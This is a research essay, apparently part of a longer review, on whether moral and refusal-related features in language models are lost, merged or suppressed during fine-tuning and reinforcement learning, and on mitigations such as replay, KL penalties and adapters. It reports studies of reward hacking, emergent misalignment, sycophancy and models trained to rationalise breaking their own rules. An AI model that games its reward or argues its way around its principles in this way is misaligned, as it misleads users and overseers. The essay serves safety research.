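Training keeps renewing a useful feature that is frequently active, but it also has more opportunities to change that feature. If honesty reduced the reward in many tasks, training would push against a general honesty direction far more often than against a narrow concern that those tasks never activated. So although a broad direction is harder to displace through competition for capacity, it is easier to change through the reward itself.

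### Changed but not deleted

A crowded toy network sometimes merged features that occurred together. If a language model did this with moral features, it might keep what they have in common and lose their differences. In one dilemma that Reblitz-Richardson used, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. A model that had merged care with respect for authority would still represent the situation as morally important, but not that one concern favoured giving the drug and the other opposed it.

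His probes for such dilemmas suggest that the models he studied had kept much more detail than this. Most of the direction for a dilemma lay outside the plane of its two moral categories, so the models also represented something specific to the conflict. Such a narrow feature would be among the first lost if capacity ran short.

Concern for people could also merge with something the reward does favour. In programming tasks, a good result for the user and a passed test nearly always occur together. If training merged their representations into one feature, that feature would still be active when the model did something useful for the user, but it would also be active when the model passed a test by cheating.

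Warmth and approval already seem to be connected in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a vector for love was especially active when the model was too agreeable. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally disagreed politely, but it encouraged the belief when the researchers strengthened the vector. When they weakened it, the model disagreed more bluntly, and in a wider set of tests it became less flattering but harsher. This suggests that rewarding users' approval could strengthen a feature that looks like care while making that feature worse for the people concerned. It does not show that the model has merged its features for warmth and approval, since one vector can have several effects.

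A probe trained on ordinary examples of care might respond just as strongly after such a change. To detect the change, researchers would need cases where only one of the merged features applies, such as a program that passes every test but harms the person who asked for it.

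## Have value-laden features been seen to disappear after further training?

No published study appears to have tracked a feature that represents harm to people through a long reinforcement learning run and found that it disappeared. Several groups have compared a model's features before and after training, but most have not checked which features carry values. Others have measured how often a model refuses harmful requests after training, but the refusal rate can change even if every feature is intact.

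### Counting features before and after

The closest thing to a direct count comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, using the same data both times. They then trained crosscoders to compare each trained model with its original. For each dictionary entry, they calculated

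$$\mathrm{NRN} = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{trained}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{original}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{trained}} \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the entry's vector in each model. The ratio is 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, close to 0 if only the original model uses the feature, and close to 1 if only the trained model does.

Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, whose vectors were at least four times as long in the trained model as in the original, and a noticeable number near 0, which the model seemed to have discarded. Reinforcement learning produced very few at either end. A Llama model showed the same pattern. The models' behaviour also fits this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6 to 30.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1 percent after reinforcement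 learning.

This is evidence against large-scale feature loss during reinforcement learning on mathematics. But the training was much shorter than a frontier developer's, and a count made up mostly of ordinary features would barely change if a few rare ones disappeared.

Shi and colleagues also listed the 50 most distinctive features at each of five checkpoints. The lists stayed largely the same during supervised fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning they had almost nothing in common until near the end. The researchers interpret this as continual reorganisation, which could put rarely used features at risk. A more mundane possible explanation is that so few features differed much from the original model that small fluctuations were enough to change the list.

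They then looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on questions that only this model answered correctly. There were 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. When the researchers amplified these features in the original models, those models answered 12.5 to 56 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the test. This suggests that training had strengthened existing features. However, the original models had got all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance could only raise their scores, and guessing among four answers would get 25 percent right. Strengthening some features can take capacity from another feature whose own arrow does not change, as the pentagon example showed.

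### When a missing feature is still there

A crosscoder can make a feature look lost when it is only weaker. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes of this kind of error. The usual training method penalises long vectors, so if a feature is weaker in one model, the penalty can shrink that model's vector for it to zero even though the feature is still present in the activations. The crosscoder can also represent one shared feature with a different dictionary entry for each model, so that each entry seems to belong to only one of them.

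They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and its chat version. The crosscoder listed 3,176 entries that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For each entry $j$, the researchers looked for the multiple of its chat vector that best explained the base model's activations $h$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2$$

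Here $f_j(x)$ is how active the entry is on input $x$. If the feature is absent from the base model, $\beta_j$ should be close to zero compared with the same quantity for the chat model. Refined versions of this check showed that most of the 3,176 entries were not specific to the chat model. Training that keeps only the most active entries, instead of penalising length, largely fixed the problem.

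Minder and colleagues mainly studied features that training adds, but the same errors should also affect features that training seems to remove. A feature that had only shrunk to a third of its length might get a vector of zero for the trained model. Shi and colleagues used the penalised method, so supervised fine-tuning probably discarded fewer features than their crosscoders suggest. Their result for reinforcement learning is less affected, because the errors exaggerate differences between models and Shi and colleagues found few.

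Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a test on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material. It tried two versions of the improved crosscoder that Minder and colleagues recommend. One found a relevant feature in only five of the models, and the other in only four. A new design, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between models, succeeded in all ten. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reserves part of the dictionary for features that only one model has, because the standard design is poorly suited to finding them. A model could therefore lose its concern for one kind of victim without a standard crosscoder detecting the loss.

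Even a feature that the crosscoder does find may be mislabelled. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) presents evidence that many supposed reasoning features respond to words typical of reasoning rather than to reasoning itself. Similarly, a "harm" feature might respond to words such as "poison" and survive training that ruined the model's judgement about who would get hurt.

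Further training may change some behaviors without adding or removing features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that reasoning models mostly learn when to use abilities the base model already had, such as checking an intermediate result. Similarly, a model could keep its representation of harm but stop using it when it is relevant, and a comparison of features would find nothing missing.

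### Refusals after training on reasoning

Refusals are easier to count than features, and they can change drastically. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-32B-Instruct with three reasoning models that other developers had made from it by supervised fine-tuning. The researchers asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. They also fine-tuned each reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a brief refusal.

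| Model | Score on difficult science questions | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.4% | 16.7% | not applicable |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 60.4% | 0.8% |

Of the three models, those that had become better at reasoning gave more harmful answers. We would expect this if reasoning skills took up capacity that the model had used for safety. But three models are very few, and their training data differed in other ways. The harmful questions are also only loosely related to concern for people, since one of them asks what the "f word" is in Spanish.

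Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing competition in *When Thinking Backfires*. They fine-tuned eight models on worked solutions to maths problems and measured the share of harmful requests the models complied with. On average, this share rose by about 1 percentage point after training on easier problems and by about 5 points after training on GSM8K. The share hardly changed when they used the same problem texts but trained the models only to copy earlier information.

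However, the style of the solutions mattered more than the mathematics. The researchers prepared two versions of longer GSM8K solutions, one with lazy habits, such as seeking confirmation for a first answer instead of checking it, and one without them. Training on the lazy version raised compliance by about 15 points on average, while training on the other lowered it in five of the eight models. Both versions taught the same mathematics at a similar length, so they presumably needed similar amounts of capacity. If a shortage of capacity were the main cause, their effects should have been more similar.

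Yan and colleagues nevertheless argue that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons. They identified the neurons that were most active when a model refused a harmful request. Disabling these neurons raised compliance by 13 points on average and lowered maths accuracy by 18 points. Disabling random neurons lowered compliance by 2 points and accuracy by 7. The models therefore seem to use some of the same neurons for refusal and maths.

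The researchers then measured how much activity in these neurons shrank on harmful requests during training ($\delta_{\text{safe}}$) and how much it grew on maths problems ($\delta_{\text{math}}$). They combined the two as

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}$$

which is large only if both are large. Over eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, this measure had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in compliance. The average over four models was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons.

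This is the most suggestive evidence of competition in language models, but it doesn't establish that features lost capacity. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. Sharing neurons is also normal in superposition, where each feature's direction usually involves many neurons. Two features can use the same neurons and still have directions at right angles.

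### Does reinforcement learning do the same?

Both of these studies used supervised fine-tuning, which disturbs a model more than reinforcement learning does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. It reports that the models improved at reasoning and were at least as safe as before on five sets of harmful prompts.

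They also give a theoretical reason. Suppose a model responds to a prompt $x$ by choosing among several types of response $r$, each with a probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward. If training maximises reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, the best new probabilities are

$$p^*(r \mid x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

If the reward is unrelated to harmful requests, $g$ is the same for every response to such a request, and the probabilities do not change. More generally, the share of safe responses stays the same if safety and success are statistically independent.

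The argument assumes that the model can adjust its responses to one prompt without affecting its responses to others. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so a network with limited capacity may be unable to produce the ideal set of probabilities. The theorem therefore rules out one way of losing safety, in which the reward favours unsafe responses, but it assumes that competition for capacity does not occur.

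Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduces refusals in some models. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text and one whose pretraining ended with safety data. Both then received the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on a maths task. They learned the task about equally well, but the version that had seen safety data lost far fewer of its refusals.

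The same training, with the same demand for new skills, can therefore do very different amounts of damage depending on what the model learned before. This might explain why Cho and colleagues found no loss in the Qwen models. It also fits the idea that strongly represented features are harder to displace, although the experiment measured refusals, not the length or overlap of any vector.

### Is the feature gone, or just unused?

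A change in behaviour can't show that a feature is gone. Yan and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. The 32-billion-parameter model complied with 23 percent of harmful requests with reasoning switched on and 8 percent with it switched off. Both conditions used the same weights, so the model can't have lost any features between them.

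Researchers can use three tests to tell feature loss from suppression.

The first test is to train a new linear probe to detect the feature from the further-trained model's activations. If it works as well as a probe did on the original model, the information is still there. A partial loss of capacity should make the probe's readings noisier. The test cases need to be difficult, because a probe that only detects alarming words could pass easy ones even if the model no longer represented the danger.

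Another test is to steer the model with the feature's old vector. If the old behaviour returns, later layers can still respond to the feature. But steering supplies the signal from outside, so it can't show that the model still computes the feature from its input. In the example from the section on compression, steering restored refusals even though the narrow text encoder had failed to pass on what triggers them.

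Finally, researchers can retrain the model briefly. If it recovers with far fewer examples than it would need to learn the behaviour for the first time, some of the original mechanism probably survived. The transformer that learned English and French recovered its French this quickly, as long as French text returned before its French representations had degraded.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, applied a probe and brief retraining to reasoning models. They trained the probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, then ran it on every token of the model's reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's score rose during the reasoning to about the same level as in much safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop the researchers call the *refusal cliff*.

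They traced the drop to a small number of *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Disabling 3 percent of the heads, without any retraining, brought harmful answers below 10 percent, so the models must still have had most of what they needed to refuse.

The probe may have learned to recognise harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal were all responses to harmful requests, while its other examples came from ordinary conversations. This hardly matters for the question of values, since a model that recognises harm until the last moment has not lost its representation of harm.

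Yin and colleagues also repaired two models by fine-tuning them on the 700 examples with the largest drops. Both models had previously undergone supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's output. On one set of harmful requests, harmful answers fell from 32 to 5 percent in one model and from 31 to 3 percent in the other. Their scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by only about one point.

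The recovery in *Safety Tax* is harder to interpret. After training on 1,000 refusal examples, s1.1-32B gave harmful answers 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for the model it came from. This looks more like learning new refusal behavior than recovering what was lost. A fair test would also use the same examples to train a model that had never learned to refuse, to see how quickly it learned.

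The same repair cut the average reasoning score of s1.1-32B from 63 to 32 percent, below the original model's 41 percent. The refusal examples in this repair contained only a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, so they may simply have taught the model to stop reasoning, rather than taking back capacity that reasoning had used. When Huang and colleagues used refusal examples with long reasoning instead, the average score fell only to 56 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers 31 percent of the time.

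Disappearance is harder to test for when a behaviour depends on several features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several distinct refusal directions in three models, so a weak signal along one does not prove that the others have disappeared. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction from four reasoning models made them more compliant, but typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning problems by 5 to 30 percent. In earlier work on ordinary chat models, the same operation did little damage. Refusal may therefore overlap more with other abilities in reasoning models, as we would expect in a more crowded layer. However, these were different models, and nobody measured the overlap in one model before and after its reasoning training.

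### Other reasons a model might behave worse

Training may instead change which kind of character the model plays. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. One explanation is that training strengthens the "toxic persona" feature described earlier, which the model already had. Its representation of harm could remain intact, and might even help it play a malicious character.

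*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning lowered a model's scores by 0.27 to 0.46 even on tests unrelated to health. A model that had first received reinforcement learning for beneficial traits lost only 0.07 to 0.16 on the same tests. A few harmful examples are unlikely to use up enough capacity to displace so many separate values at once, whereas a change of character would affect them all together.

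Emergent misalignment can also follow from *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task. If a model learns to cheat on tests during a long run of programming tasks, it is easy to mistake the resulting misalignment for capacity competition, in which everything else the model learned displaced its values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites work by Jose and Stastny in which documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model learned to hack.

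Training can also act directly against a value. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, to follow a short list of rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as maths problems and for refusing the same requests in plain language.

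Without the training on rules, harmful answers to the maths versions rose from 8 to 82 percent within 60 steps. The models that had learned the rules reached only 60 percent by then, but caught up by step 120. The original model still refused almost all plain requests, so it had learned an exception rather than lost the ability to refuse.

The written reasoning also suggests that the models still represented the rules. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models that had learned the rules wrote that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". They could hardly have written this without representing the rule and its connection to the request. The model without the extra training did this before only 34 percent of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

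The rules also included a preference for America, which often weakened when the model was rewarded for breaking other rules, even though the new rewards did not target it. This result is closer to the capacity hypothesis, but drift or a general weakening of the character to which all the rules belonged could also explain it. In one of the three versions of the rules, the preference was the reason for all the others, so rewarding the model for breaking those could have undermined the preference as well. Other traits lasted better. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the models still cheated less than the original model on a set of simpler written tasks.

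Readout misalignment could also cause sudden failures, because chat behaviour depends heavily on a few positions in the text. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that 40 percent of the new features were mostly active on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The refusal cliff also occurs at a marker, the one that ends the model's reasoning. If later layers picked up the wrong signal at a marker, a representation of harm could be intact everywhere else and still not affect the reply. However, the heads that Yin and colleagues found seem to actively suppress refusal, not just fail to pick up the representation of harm.

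### What would point to capacity competition?

These explanations predict different findings in a trained model. The table includes loss through drift, which Luo and colleagues observed in small transformers.

| Cause | Can a new probe still read the feature? | Does fixing only the later layers help? | Does adding more unrelated skills make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity competition | Poorly or not at all | Very little | Yes |
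| Drift of an unused feature | Eventually not | Very little once the feature is lost | Not if the amount of training stays the same |
| Readout misalignment | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Direct training against a behaviour | Usually | Usually | No |
| Change of character | Usually | Often | Only if the skills favour a worse character |

The last column offers the clearest test. Researchers could train copies of one model on one, ten or a hundred new skills, keeping the number of steps and the learning rate the same. If competition for capacity matters, a rarely used value-laden feature should become harder to read as the number of skills increases. The skills would have to be unrelated to the value and to one another, since features that occur together can share capacity. No published experiment on language models appears to have done this. The comparison of lazy and careful maths solutions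 comes closest to holding the demand for skill constant, and something other than competition for capacity must explain the large difference between them.

In the squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues, the number of competitors needed to push out a feature is proportional to the layer's width. If language models behave similarly, a model twice as wide should be able to learn about twice as much before it loses the same feature. To test this, researchers would have to give both models the same further training and keep their depth and pretraining as similar as possible.

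Comparisons between existing models don't settle the matter. Half of the models that Yan and colleagues tested were *mixture-of-experts* models, which have several alternative sets of weights and use only some of them for each token. These models have more parameters than comparable ordinary models but don't necessarily have wider layers. The extra parameters did not reliably protect refusals. After training on GSM8K, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 3.6 points in the mixture-of-experts models and 6.5 in the others. With the lazy solutions, however, it rose by about 17 points in the mixture-of-experts models and 13 in the others.

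Competition for capacity should also affect weak and overlapping features first. Drift and weight decay could make weak features unusable early too, so losing a weak feature early doesn't identify the cause. A better test would compare two rare features of equal length, only one of which overlaps with features that the new task strengthens. If competition for capacity is the cause, the overlapping feature should become harder to read while the other remains clear. Wasilewski and colleagues saw weak, overlapping features shrink fastest in small networks, but nobody appears to have tested this with moral features in a language model.

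Capacity competition also predicts that a small change to later layers cannot bring the feature back, since, as Masip and colleagues point out, later layers cannot recover capacity that an earlier layer has lost. Researchers have partly tested this for refusals. Disabling a few attention heads restored most of them, which is evidence against capacity competition. But developers deliberately train models to refuse, and a model may have many chances to use that ability. A narrow concern that the model learned only from pretraining could be much easier to lose, and the tests on refusals give little information about whether it survives.

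## What can keep a rarely used feature in place?

A network can lose a rarely used feature because the feature adds too little to the reward, because stronger features crowd it out, or because the weights that produce it drift. Developers can address each cause, mostly with methods from research on forgetting in general.

### Replaying old data

Developers can replay earlier data, such as pretraining text, by mixing it into later training. A feature that represents harm to people, though useless in programming exercises, is active and useful again on the replayed text.

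The crowding example gives an idea of how much replay this takes. Suppose the squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues has 10 dimensions and 20 task features, and all features are active on 6 percent of inputs ($k = 30$). Their formula gives another feature some capacity only if its importance, relative to a task feature's, exceeds

$$\frac{2 \cdot 20}{27 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 20} \approx 0.129$$

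A feature with an importance of 0.2 gets 0.04 of a dimension, and the network responds to it 38 percent as strongly as it should.

Now suppose the feature is equally common in the task data and the replayed text, but affects the correct output only in the replayed text, where its importance is $v$. If the replayed text has weight $r$ in the training loss and the task data has weight $1 - r$, the best network is the same as if the feature had importance $rv$ everywhere. This follows from the same loss, provided that the task features matter equally in both kinds of data. When $v = 0.5$, the replayed text needs a weight above 26 percent to keep the feature in place, and when $v = 0.1$, no weight is enough.

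If the feature is never active in the task data, the weight given to replayed text hardly affects the best arrangement of features, because the feature is useful and causes interference only in that text. Its importance there must still exceed roughly the same threshold. Replay would then help mainly by restoring the feature as drift and weight decay erode it.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested replay without the original data. They generated text with a frozen copy of the model, then penalised the model being trained when its predictions on that text differed from the copy's. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but adding the penalty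 prevented almost all of this loss.

It worked less well when the model was nearly full. In one experiment, models with 6 million parameters were pretrained on English and Spanish, then trained further on Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, a model could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but after 17,000 tokens per parameter, it had to lose some English to improve.

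This is the most direct evidence so far that a shortage of capacity can cause forgetting in language models. But the models were tiny, and Marek and colleagues inferred the models' spare capacity from their size and pretraining loss. They also used supervised training, which requires a model to learn more new information than reinforcement learning does.

Another weakness of general replay is that it seldom activates rare features. The usual replay batch in these experiments was 64 short passages, a quarter of the size of the task batch. If one passage in 10,000 activates a feature, such a passage would appear about once every 156 steps. Developers could choose passages that involve harm to people, but they would have to know which concerns they wanted to protect.

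The choice of data seems to matter. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed good examples into fine-tuning data that would otherwise make a model broadly misaligned. Random examples helped only moderately and made answers less coherent. The best results came from examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did, after the researchers removed refusals.

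Replay takes extra computation and may add little to a short reinforcement learning run. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks about images, one after another. With supervised fine-tuning, the model's performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points, or 2.8 points with 25 percent replay. With reinforcement learning and no replay, it fell by only 0.4 points.

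At least one developer reports using replay after pretraining. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing new training data with some of the original model's post-training data and with text generated by that model. The report presents this as a safeguard for fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence of whether developers use replay in long reinforcement learning runs.

### Penalising change

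Many reinforcement learning set-ups subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The training algorithm measures the divergence on the model's responses to the training prompts. The penalty therefore gives some importance to any feature that affected the starting model's responses to those prompts, even if it earns no reward. For example, if a feature representing harm to patients made the starting model add a warning to a hospital program, losing that feature would change the response and incur a penalty.

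A feature that is never active in training does not affect these responses, so neither the reward nor the penalty acts directly on its arrow. The penalty also doesn't stop other features' arrows from moving closer to it.

Even when the feature is active, the penalty may be too weak to preserve a rare behaviour. Suppose the starting model raises a concern in 1 percent of its responses to a prompt, and training eliminates these responses without changing the relative frequencies of the others. The divergence is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.0001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *ARMOR* (2026) states more generally that this direction of the divergence does not penalise a model for dropping valid responses that the starting model gave. The divergence in the opposite direction, which Marek and colleagues used on replayed text, would grow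 without limit as the concern's probability approached zero.

Some evidence suggests that a penalty protects mainly the contexts where developers apply it. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, trained Qwen models on about 8,500 maths problems with the usual penalty on responses. The divergence on responses stayed low, but the probabilities the models gave to the problem texts drifted steadily away from their original values. However, this drift doesn't show that the models lost any features.

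The method in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) relied on a language model to follow certain instructions that its reinforcement learning never trained directly. The model became worse at following them, and in every run its score eventually fell to zero. Penalties on those same uses of the model prevented the collapse. Similarly, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that, with a penalty on general chat data, behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially unchanged while the model learned to answer questions about its own behaviour.

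Kaczér and colleagues provide the main evidence that a penalty's effect is not purely local. They applied a penalty only to the narrow data that would normally cause emergent misalignment, such as bad medical or legal advice, and it still largely prevented misaligned answers to general questions. But the penalty also kept the models from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have protected the rest of the model by blocking the change that would have spread. That kind of protection would not help a feature against random drift.

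Two comparisons of reinforcement learning with and without the penalty suggest that the penalty is not the main reason models forget little during such training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using either $\beta = 0.05$ or no penalty. The balance between the models' gains and losses was similar in both cases, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The tests for losses included two sets of safety prompts.

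Lai and colleagues got a more mixed result when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven tasks in sequence. Its average score on those tasks was 60.0 percent with the penalty and 59.5 without it. On a separate test of whether the model reports objects that are not in a picture, the version trained without the penalty scored 74.2 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 88.5 for the version with the penalty and 86.6 for the original. But it did better than the version with the penalty when both answered directly, at 87.6 percent against 84.0, so it still had the visual information it needed. Training without the penalty was also unstable, and the researchers had to restart it several times.

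A strong penalty interferes with learning. *ARMOR* reports that developers typically use a $\beta$ of at most 0.1, and that a $\beta$ of 1 kept training stable only by preventing improvement. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), even a $\beta$ of 0.04 lowered accuracy on maths problems, although it delayed the collapse of a long training run. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty that preserves the relative frequencies of correct responses but does not penalize the model for moving away from incorrect ones. This could preserve a habit of writing careful solutions, but only on problems that appear in training.

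In long runs, developers may also change the model that the penalty uses for comparison. The experiments in *ARMOR*, which imitate the later part of a long run, penalise divergence from the best version so far. If a feature had already faded in that version, the penalty would tend to keep it faded.

### Freezing the old weights

A low-rank adapter trains only the added term $BA$ and leaves the original weights $W$ fixed, so they don't drift or shrink through weight decay. If developers apply weight decay to the adapter, the decay pulls the model back towards its original state.

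But later layers receive the output of $W + BA$, so an adapter can still remove a feature from what they read. Let $\phi$ be the feature's vector in the layer's input. An adapter of rank 1 with

$$B = -\frac{W\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}, \qquad A = \phi^T$$

gives $(W + BA)\phi = 0$. The feature is then missing from this layer's output, although every original weight is intact. Developers could restore it by removing the adapter, but they would also lose the new skill.

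An adapter is unlikely to target a rarely used feature precisely by accident. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an adapter of rank 16 responds to only 16 input directions, which contain on average 0.4 percent of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector. The greater risk is probably that the adapter strengthens task features whose output vectors overlap with that of the old feature.

Experimental results are mixed on how much adapters reduce forgetting. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that a chemistry model trained with LoRA diverged much less from its original than one trained with full fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of divergence predicts forgetting. But when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, LoRA learned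 less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for both methods, which may not have suited LoRA.

These experiments were supervised, and the reinforcement learning runs in which adapters matched full training were fairly short. So it is uncertain whether an adapter would preserve rare features over a very long run, even if it could learn the task.

### More width

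A wider layer can keep a rarely used feature in place. In the crowding example with 20 task features, doubling the layer from 10 to 20 dimensions lowers the importance threshold from 0.129 to 0.069. A feature with an importance of 0.1 then gets 0.03 of a dimension and 33 percent of the correct response. With 21 dimensions, every feature gets its own dimension, and adding more has no further effect.

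Real networks have no such clear limit, but Guha and Lakshman's *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024), which Masip and colleagues cite, reports that each further increase in width reduces forgetting by less. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but replay made a much bigger difference than size.

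Larger models do not always forget less. Lai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 3 billion (7.1 points compared with 4.4), though the models came from different generations, so size may not be the reason. With reinforcement learning, both forgot less than half a point. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports similarly little forgetting in robot-control models that learned several tasks through reinforcement learning. It attributes this partly to the large pretrained models, but removing any of the other contributing factors also caused severe forgetting.

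A wider network takes more compute, since doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in each matrix. Developers also have to choose the width before pretraining, so they can't easily increase it when a long reinforcement learning run starts to crowd out old features.

### Separate experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, one of the alternative sets of weights, or *experts*, might compute a feature for harm to people. If programming tasks never use that expert, training on those tasks gives its weights no gradient. Masip and colleagues conjecture that this kind of isolation could reduce forgetting, but they do not test this conjecture.

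The isolation would be incomplete. In the usual design, all experts add their output to the same activations, so features from different experts still share dimensions. Training can also change the *router*, which assigns tokens to experts. A feature could then stop working because the relevant tokens no longer reach its expert, even though that expert's weights are unchanged. Developers also often train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly, so any expert is less likely to remain unused.

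Developers already use mixture-of-experts designs in models that undergo long reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mainly because they save computation, although the model needs more memory to store every expert. Yan and colleagues got mixed results for refusals in such models, which gives little reason to rely on the design for safety. A more direct test would be to record which experts process descriptions of harm, then check whether a feature survives longer when programming tasks rarely use those experts.
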